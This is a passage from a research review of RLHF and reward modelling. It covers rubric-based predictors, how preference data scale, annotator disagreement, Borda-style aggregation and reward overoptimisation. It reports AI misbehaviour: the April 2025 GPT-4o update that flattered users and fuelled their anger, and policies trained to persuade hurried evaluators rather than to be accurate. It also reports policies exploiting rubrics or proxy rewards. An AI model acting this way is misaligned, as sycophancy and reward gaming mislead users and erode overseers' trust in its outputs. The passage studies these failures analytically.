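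The baseline suggests a more modest conclusion than Xie and colleagues' claim that the signal in preference data is highly compressible. The rubric added about 6.5 points, so Qwen3-8B scored around 74% without the rubric or any comparisons. Seventy comparisons were enough to adjust a judgement the model already had, which is much easier than creating one. RewardBench 2 also includes mathematics and precise instruction-following, so a high score does not only measure how well a model predicts human taste.

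Methods for writing rubrics are still changing. *CDRRM* (2026) criticises earlier generated rubrics for being too coarse and having overlapping criteria, and derives new rubrics by contrasting preferred and rejected answers.

The lists are also getting longer. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in experiments. They weighted the criteria to match rankings by AI models, so their results are not direct evidence about human preference. With two of the three language models used for scoring, the weighted criteria agreed with ordinary reward models about as often as the reward models agreed with one another on a test of helpfulness against harmfulness. Agreement was lower with the third scoring model and on the other tests.

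Some of these criteria can't be scored just by reading the answer. To score sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues remove the user's opinion from the prompt, generate new answers, and check whether the substance changes. A person comparing two answers to a single prompt never sees that evidence, so here a written criterion can capture a distinction that ordinary comparisons miss.

A restricted list can also be useful because some of the preferences it fails to predict are ones developers would rather not have. When trained on labels with a deliberate gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric passed on much less of it.

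### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Two predictors of human preference can be equally accurate but make errors on different answers, so one may be more vulnerable to overoptimisation than the other.

Feature lists may be safer in this respect. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate answers from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including factuality, readability and enough detail. They added length as a feature and fitted the weights to human comparisons. For a controlled test, they used a large existing preference model in place of people, both to label the training pairs and to grade the answers that each new predictor selected by best-of-n sampling.

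With a good predictor, the two scores should rise together as n grows. The rank correlation between the scores, which is 1 when they always rise together, was between 0.93 and 1.00 for the feature-based predictors. For an ordinary preference model, it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on a set of Reddit comparisons. The feature-based predictors had only 14 weights to fit, so they were far less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

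Go and colleagues also used each predictor to choose the best of 16 answers, and asked Claude 2 to compare the choice with a random one from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the selected answer won this share of the time:

| Predictor | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preference model, built from Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% |
| "Helpfulness" alone, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 70.7% |
| All 14 features, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% |
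| All 14 features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% |
| Ordinary preference model, trained on a larger dataset | 82.9% |

The first and third rows used the same underlying model and the same comparisons, so the list itself helped when data were scarce. But asking only how helpful the answer is gave most of that advantage, and an ordinary model caught up with more training data. On the Reddit comparisons, the difference between the two Flan-T5-XL predictors was within the margin of error. The candidate answers also varied widely in quality, and some were bad enough for a short list to reject. For example, when asked what one can create with Java programming, the small model that wrote the answers once replied only "Robots".

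A list of features can also fail in its own ways when a policy is trained to maximise its score. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward that included this weight would push a policy away from the subject even when a user asked about it. Gaebler and colleagues also note that policies can exploit rubrics that have hand-set weights and use a language model as judge.

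### Noise, and judgements inside the list

The unexplained third of the reward model's gain includes information that was missing from the embeddings, and may include bias or other patterns specific to a dataset, so it doesn't measure what people can't express. A list that does as well as a reward model may still be incomplete, because both could be missing the same things.

Noise in the labels also limits how well any predictor can match them. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A predictor that always picked the answer most contractors would choose would match a single contractor's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if the disagreement comes entirely from pairs that split people evenly, and 84% if people disagree equally often on every pair.

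If HH-RLHF is similarly noisy, accuracies of 71% and 72% could be close to the highest achievable accuracy or more than ten points below it. If they are that far below, the labels could reflect distinctions that neither the feature list nor the preference model captures.

A dataset can also show people's preferences only about the ways its paired answers differ. Responses in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment used one model with instructions to express diverse values, and its responses differed more in content. If one answer is relevant and polite and the other is neither, a short list of features will predict the choice. When both are relevant, polite and accurate, they score about the same on most of the features, and the formula gives each about a 50% chance, though people may still clearly prefer one. Fine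 distinctions should matter most between two good answers, and average accuracy on older data, much of it from weak models, hardly tests whether a short list captures them.

The features can also be hard to detect. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4's instructions defined truthful responses as "objectively correct" but did not explain how to identify them. A criterion like "gets the facts right" would separate the two summaries about the unpaid loan, which tied on word overlap, but only if the scorer understands who lent money to whom. The list is short because a large network does the difficult work of detecting the features, and GPT-4 had itself been trained with RLHF.

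A capable language model applying about two dozen ordinary words predicted one large set of human choices as well as a dedicated preference model did. This rules out the strongest claim about human comparisons, that they capture qualities nobody could name. They do still capture qualities that a simple program can't compute from the text with a formula such as length or word overlap. Comparisons also show how much each quality matters to a particular group of people for a particular task, and they reveal preferences that developers would not have thought to list or would not have wanted. With a good language model as the judge, learning these things may take dozens of comparisons instead of millions.

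## What is gained and lost by pooling many people's judgements

A "large and diverse" preference dataset may contain many comparisons, varied prompts and answers, or the judgements of many people, and it can have one of these without the others. When Bai and colleagues checked, roughly 20 crowdworkers were producing about 80% of their data. The team hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

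### More comparisons

Bai and colleagues measured how the accuracy of their preference models grew with the amount of data. On the helpfulness comparisons, it roughly followed this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters in the preference model and D is the number of comparisons. Each doubling of the data adds the same amount, 0.015 × log 2. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. A doubling adds about 1.0 percentage point if the logarithm is natural, or about 0.45 if it is base 10. The natural logarithm seems more likely, because Stiennon and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.1% per doubling for summaries, though that was a different task.

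The returns are small either way. At one percentage point per doubling of the data, going from 72% to 77% would take five doublings, or about 2.6 million comparisons instead of 80,000.

The gain also depends on the dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four public datasets. SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, produced the largest average gains each time the data doubled, between 2.4% and 4.7%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often left scores unchanged and sometimes lowered them. SafeRLHF gave the best results on the safety questions at every size, and 10,000 of its comparisons did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

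Pooling many comparisons protects against random mistakes. Shen, Sharma and Qin swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs, and most of the reward models kept around 90% or more of their best accuracy. If 75% of people choose answer A, swapping 30% of the labels at random still leaves A with 60%. The reward model therefore still scores A higher, but with less confidence, as A's lead falls from 1.10 points to 0.41. Errors that many annotators share, such as trusting a confident tone, don't cancel out.

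The largest public test of size used votes from a web forum. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other kinds of data. The effect of more training data depended on the test:

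| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting answers with planted errors, or well-written ones that are off topic or incomplete | Steady gains | Steady gains | Steady gains |
| Picking the correct answer in mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following | No gains on any of six tests | Weak gains on two tests, losses on some harder ones | Gains on all six |
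| Matching subjective preferences | No trend | No trend | No trend |

Style explains part of the last row. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. More data slowly raised the second figure, so the models relied less on length. But some of the tests came from LMArena voters or from GPT-4, whose choices are sensitive to length and formatting. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still didn't help.

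The team suspects that forum voters' preferences conflict with those of the people and models whose preferences the tests reflect. If so, millions of extra votes from one community mostly give a more precise estimate of what that community likes.

Training on the votes first still helped, but less so when more ordinary comparisons followed. It raised the largest model's accuracy on LMArena votes from 64.8% to 66.7% with 7,000 ordinary comparisons, and from 68.1% to 68.9% with 800,000.

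### More varied prompts and answers

In a smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on a wide range of subjects brought little benefit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board predicted LMArena votes as well as a model trained on the whole network (62.9% and 62.8%), scored slightly lower on RewardBench (83.3% and 84.4%) and did better on another test, RM-Bench (75.0% and 72.5%). A model trained on Reddit votes, which cover far more of everyday life, predicted only 55.1% of LMArena votes.

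One explanation is that good answers have much the same qualities in every subject, and that StackExchange voters reward those qualities more reliably than Reddit voters do. Another is that the model could already judge answers and needed only a little training, on any subject, to do so consistently. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Variety among the answers matters more directly, because a comparison gives information only about how its two answers differ. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate when both answers had high scores. Such answers are harder to tell apart, and the early data contained few pairs of them. The team therefore gave the crowdworkers improved models about once a week, which added many more good answers to the dataset.

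Some differences in people's preferences rarely appear, however good the models are. For example, some users who write that they are struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no number of annotators can reveal this difference.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes an effort to collect preferences from a wider range of people. Its 1,500 participants came from many countries and included samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. They talked with language models about values and disputed topics and rated the responses, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Researchers can therefore check whose preferences a reward model has learned, which they cannot do with anonymous ratings.

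Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that the answers in PRISM were too alike for this variety of people to have much effect. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that the researchers had selected to express different values along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasising economic and physical security to emphasising self-expression.

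People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of participants. Four answers sampled from one model included at least one traditional answer in only 15% of cases.

The team tested whether models could learn these values through training. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always chose the answer closer to one value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on its choices among PRISM's original answers barely changed the models, which beat their untrained versions only about half the time. The team then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Fine-tuning on choices among these raised the win rate to about 70–90%. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so the win rates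 do not measure how satisfied real people would be. But it was equally consistent in both conditions, and the difference came from the answers it could choose from.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so they cannot show whether two people would disagree about the same answers.

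### More people

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the number of people separately from the amount of data. They used real conversations with chatbots and had a language model infer from each user's next message how satisfied the user was. They then built pairs of equal-sized training sets, with one set in each pair drawing on ten times as many users as the other. The reward models trained on data from more users consistently did better on RM-Bench.

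This is good evidence that a thousand judgements from many people are more useful than a thousand from a few. But more users bring more varied conversations, which may account for some of the gain. RM-Bench also mostly tests factual accuracy, mathematics, code and safety, where people largely agree on the right choice, so the result does not show that the reward models learned anything about users' differing tastes.

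### What one score does to a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.6, which gives A a lead of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If 60% of judgements favour answer A, the pooled result doesn't show whether everyone slightly prefers A but often misjudges, or whether two groups have opposite tastes. It also doesn't show whether the 60% barely care while the choice matters enormously to the 40%. Pooling datasets can also hide disagreement, since jokes and an informal tone help an answer in some datasets and hurt it in others.

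Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest majority preference into an answer the policy gives almost every time. In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the policy's odds of giving A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(lead/β). If the starting model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A 98% of the time. It would keep the 60–40 split only if β were 1.

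*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem of strong minority preferences with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to leave the grants out, which makes most users slightly happier but seriously harms the few who need the money.

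Suppose 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% each gain twenty. Including the information is better by an average of 3.2 units per user (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but the reward model scores leaving it out 1.39 points higher.

Developers could ask people how much they care. Bai and colleagues' interface recorded the strength of each preference, but the team used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if developers maximised average benefit, a small group with extreme preferences could dominate.

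### An election among answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks three or more answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

For example, suppose a model can give a long, a medium or a short answer. Of the people judging, 60% prefer long, then medium, then short, and 40% prefer medium, then short, then long.

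| Answer | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda count (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 60% over medium, 60% over short | 0.6 |
| Medium | 40% over long, 100% over short | 0.7 |
| Short | 40% over long, 0% over medium | 0.2 |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the long one to either alternative. Without the short answer in the data, the long one would score highest. The scores therefore depend on which answers people compared, as well as on what people want.

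This also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely placed the short answer above the medium one, the medium answer's count would fall to 0.4 and the long answer would win.

Borda counting isn't always a bad outcome, since here it favours an answer that nobody ranks last. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when individual differences act like random noise that is equally large for every answer. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because people's reactions to one answer vary much more than their reactions to the other. No method can always recover average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

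### Error that more data cannot remove

A single score also limits how well anyone can predict individual choices. Suppose again that 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. The best single prediction is a 60% chance of A, which has an average loss of 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 from predicting 50%. A model given each person's group could bring the loss to zero.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, proved a general version of this result. However large the network, the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model cannot fall below

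2 × ρ × K × (variance between the groups) + H

Here K is the number of groups, and each group makes up at least a share ρ of the population. The variance measures how much the groups differ in their average probability of choosing an answer, and H is an entropy term for the randomness in the data. The minimum loss rises as the groups' preferences diverge.

Some of what looks like noise in preference data may therefore be predictable. Disagreement between annotators limits a model's accuracy only when the model has no information about who is judging.

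### Why annotators disagree

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much disagreement comes from real differences rather than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

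The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them into ten causes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt that the answers read differently | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
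| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and either could suit a reasonable person.

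The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with one another on how to classify them. Still, most of the annotators' disagreements involved style or ambiguity, and only a minority involved errors. This complicates the case for human comparisons, because people disagree about tone, detail and taste, which are among the fine distinctions that hand-written measures handle badly. A single score keeps only a pooled version of their preferences.

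Ordinary reward models scored one answer clearly higher than the other about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. In theory, the models could have reflected the disagreement by giving both answers similar scores, but training on every annotator's label instead of the majority choice didn't make them do so.

### Keeping the disagreement

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer an average score and a variance, which should be larger when people are likely to disagree. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred answer about 66% of the time, as often as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It was better at detecting strong disagreement, with an AUC of 0.615 compared with the ordinary model's 0.458 (guessing gives 0.5). A different version reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These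 are improvements, but the models still missed much of the disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied a similar idea to HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others judged harmfulness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did so 32% of the time when the team used the average score and 13% when they used the low end of the range. With the low end, accuracy on helpfulness was two points below the ordinary model's. This cautious rule reduced harmful choices by avoiding answers some people would strongly reject, but it could also suppress harmless answers that divide people.

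Another remedy is to learn several reward functions and choose among them for each user. Training a separate reward model for every person would require a lot of data from each one and lose the main benefit of pooling, which is that random mistakes cancel. As a compromise, MiCRo uses pooled comparisons to train several small scoring layers on top of one shared network. It then learns to weight the layers based on a description of what the user wants.

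Shen, Yao and colleagues tested this on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison comes with a criterion such as clarity, humour or scientific rigour. With 50 labelled examples per criterion to set the weights, MiCRo averaged 82.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a single reward function. Setting the weights from 16 labelled test comparisons per criterion, instead of from a description, raised its average accuracy to 89.7%.

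The single reward function did so badly partly because its training data mixed opposing criteria without labelling them. When both methods were trained on a large general dataset instead, the gap on RPR shrank to about one point (81.1% against 80.0%). The test also used stated criteria in place of real people, who seldom explain what they want so clearly. A reward model that adapts to its users may also learn preferences that developers would not want to serve. Shen, Yao and colleagues recommend checking each scoring layer against safety data and switching off any that favours harmful answers.

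## What optimising the learned score adds, and when it does harm

The simplest way to use preference comparisons is to discard the rejected answers and fine-tune the model to imitate the preferred ones. RLHF instead trains a reward model and then a policy, which takes more work and can go wrong in more ways. It can produce better answers than imitation, but the answers get worse again if training goes on too long.

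### What imitation leaves out

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning identifies the model's own bad answers and makes them less likely. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, gives fabrication as an example in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). If the reward model can detect made-up claims, training can make the policy less likely to state facts it is uncertain about.

A policy can also end up better than the answers people compared. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The better of two random answers averages 0.56, so a model that perfectly imitated the winners would improve by that much. The best of 16 answers averages 1.77. A reward model trained on pairs can score 16 answers, and even if its scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the highest-scoring one will average 0.88.

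This depends on judging being easier than writing. In Karpathy's example, an average annotator would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick one out from a few candidates.

### Why a detour through a reward model helps

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a reward model and optimising a policy against it should work better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The policy's new answers add none either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person.

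Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, by treating the policy itself as one. An answer's score is its log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the starting model. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of scores and training finds the exact optimum.

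In their experiments, the two methods produced different policies. The team trained Pythia models, which are small open language models, on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had used. The offline version applied DPO to the human comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, optimiser and settings, but the online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data.

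This gap measures the combined gain from a separate reward model and newly generated answers. It does not measure the gain over plain imitation, because DPO already learns from rejected answers.

The team tested several explanations that other researchers had proposed or that seemed plausible:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Online training keeps the policy closer to its starting model | Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
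| Extra answers make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the amount of training data, by adding prompts, barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

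Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good judge can be a simpler function than a good writer. In their maze example, a model can learn to score routes by seeing that people prefer those that reach the exit without crossing a wall. To learn to walk the maze directly, it needs examples of the right turn at every point. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so there may be enough comparisons to learn the judge but too few to learn the writer. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under a simple judge.

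This explanation predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. The team tested two such cases. The first was two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online training added only about one percentage point. The second measured quality by ROUGE-L, a form of word overlap with a reference summary. A judge must then know the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training added nothing in this case. The model hadn't reached its limit, because a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

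Both results fit, but neither is decisive. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve, and a reward model that has to predict an unseen reference may just be a bad reward model. Better evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as ones of the same size. All of this evidence comes from one task and small models.

### New answers and new judgements

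Swamy and colleagues review earlier studies that also found that online training beats offline training, but explained it differently. Song and colleagues (2024) proved that offline methods need comparisons covering a wider range of answers, because otherwise they can't control what the policy does outside the data. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that online training helps most when the highest-scoring answers lie outside the existing comparisons. In both accounts, old comparisons are a problem because they come from models that wrote differently from the policy being trained.

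Scoring new answers with an old reward model partly solves this problem, but only new human judgements add information about what people want, and the 2017 Pong agent received none.

### How a learned score goes wrong

A reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and its errors matter more as the search for high-scoring answers gets more thorough. Some errors are random. If they vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is typically only one point better. The gains are smaller than the scores suggest, but as long as the errors follow a bell curve, higher scores still mean better answers.

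For answers to actually get worse, there must be another kind of error. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model can learn that length is good, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any that people judged.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured the decline. Testing each stage of optimisation on people would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

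They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. Both depend on the reward model and on the method. For best-of-n, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

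| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward model's score rises in every row of this table, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

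Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same distance. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise it, although the team warns that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

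One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower than the sponge. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. A single question is noisier than an average, but this one also shows that the gold model makes errors.

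The reinforcement learning formula suggests why new comparisons are valuable. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run to d = 8 gains 1.35, less than the 1.79 it had gained by d = 4.5. Four rounds of distance 2, each with a reward model retrained on new comparisons, would gain 1.45 each, or 5.8 in total. Gao and colleagues derived this effect but did not test it. The calculation assumes that every round starts with an equally good reward model and that the distances add up, and the result can't hold indefinitely.

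### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as choosing among random draws from a bell curve. They proved that, in this simplified setting, the gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

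where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Moving further from the starting model is useless without more data, and more data is useless if the policy stays where it is.

If p is 1%, for example, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and any KL divergence beyond about 5.3 is wasted or harmful. A million comparisons, a hundred times as many, raise the limit by about a third, to 4.5σ.

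In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and smaller models learned from them. The best achievable gain rose roughly with the square root of log M. This pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The researchers used no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

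### When people prefer the worse answer

In these experiments, the judgments of the model standing in for people are correct by definition. Real annotators can make mistakes, and a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would reward those mistakes too. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues on questions about long passages, RLHF made the policy better at persuading hurried evaluators but hardly more accurate.

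Something similar happened in ChatGPT, a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

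OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Human raters had already shown the same preference for agreement in the HH-RLHF comparisons.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports both which hints people preferred and how much the hints helped them judge whether short social-media posts came from a person or an AI. A language model wrote a few hints for each post, and volunteers then made the judgement. For the RLHF version, the team collected 18,891 comparisons between sets of hints, trained a reward model on them, and trained Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, to score highly on that reward model.

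By its own standard, the training worked. People preferred the RLHF hints to hints from leading commercial models in 62.2% of 550 trials. But their decisions hardly improved:

| Hints shown | Correct decisions, all posts | Correct decisions, AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 45.4% |
| From Qwen without further training | 51.2% | 42.4% |
| From Qwen after RLHF | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| From Qwen after RLVR | 54.7% | 48.2% |
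| From Qwen after training on people's decisions | 63.8% | 60.8% |

The preference data show why. For AI-written posts, the team looked at pairs in which one set of hints pointed towards an AI author and the other towards a human one. People preferred the correct set only 50.8% of the time, so their choices gave almost no information about which hints would help. But when one set was more than 50 words longer than the other, they preferred the longer one 58.7% of the time.

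The most successful version also learned from people, but from the decisions they made after reading hints. Shu and colleagues recorded 21,263 of these decisions, trained a network to predict them, and rewarded the policy when the predicted decision was correct. This method requires developers to know the right answer, and for open-ended requests they usually don't.

Even this reward could be overoptimised. The network predicted that people would make correct decisions 71.2% of the time with hints from the policy trained against this reward, but they did so 63.7% of the time. With hints from a policy trained on an AI's simulated decisions, the predicted and actual rates were both 55.1%.

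### Karpathy's objection and the replies

Karpathy argues in his post that RLHF is a weak substitute for real reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, trained on whether it won. To train it with RLHF, developers would have asked people which of two board positions they liked better, collected perhaps 100,000 answers, and trained a reward model on this "vibe check". Karpathy says this would have failed because people's impressions of a position can be wrong, and because the policy would soon find meaningless positions that happen to score well. Language models also find meaningless outputs that score well, he writes, and may start answering "The the the the" to many prompts, so developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

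The study of hints supports the first reason, and the results of Gao and colleagues support the second. But the comparison with Go assumes a goal that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Karpathy himself points out that a joke or a summary has no equivalent of winning, and most of what makes a joke good is that readers find it funny. He also accepts that RLHF improves assistants.

Lambert defends RLHF against the related charge that it changes "just style". He thinks style is part of what makes information useful, and that people valued the Llama 3 chat models partly for being succinct and clever. He also describes how badly the training can go wrong. Around 2024, several small models scored close to or above GPT-4 on automatic chat tests but did not perform as well in ordinary use. The developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models reported that DPO raised human preference scores but lowered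 benchmark scores.

Karpathy wrote in August 2024 that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. RLVR has since brought real rewards to mathematics and programming, which supports his view that such rewards are powerful, but a checkable reward can also be a proxy. In the study by Shu and colleagues, the goal was to help people identify the author, but the reward checked whether the model identified the author itself. The RLVR model learned to do this correctly 85.6% of the time, yet people who read its hints were right only 54.7% of the time.

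### What this means for human comparisons as a target

The case for using human comparisons depends on optimisation improving behaviour, which it does up to a point. The comparisons can capture fine distinctions among the answers people saw but still provide little information about answers unlike them. A reward model can therefore be a much better target than word overlap and still become a bad one when training optimises a policy too far against it.

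Larger reward models, more data and new rounds of comparisons reduce the reward model's own errors, but don't correct errors that the annotators share. Correcting those requires giving annotators more time or better help, or asking a different question, such as what people did after reading the answer and whether that turned out well.

The limit on distance also makes the starting model more important. If the useful distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a single round of preference training can favour the best of what the model was already fairly likely to write, but it can do little to produce answers the model would almost never give. Repeated rounds may extend that range, but within each round most of the good answers must come from what the model learned earlier.

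## Whether the reward model's judgement comes from annotators or from pretraining

A reward model is a pretrained language model trained a little further on annotators' comparisons, so its judgement could come from either stage. If most of it comes from pretraining, the annotators' choices must contribute something other than a definition of good answers.

### How much information comparisons carry

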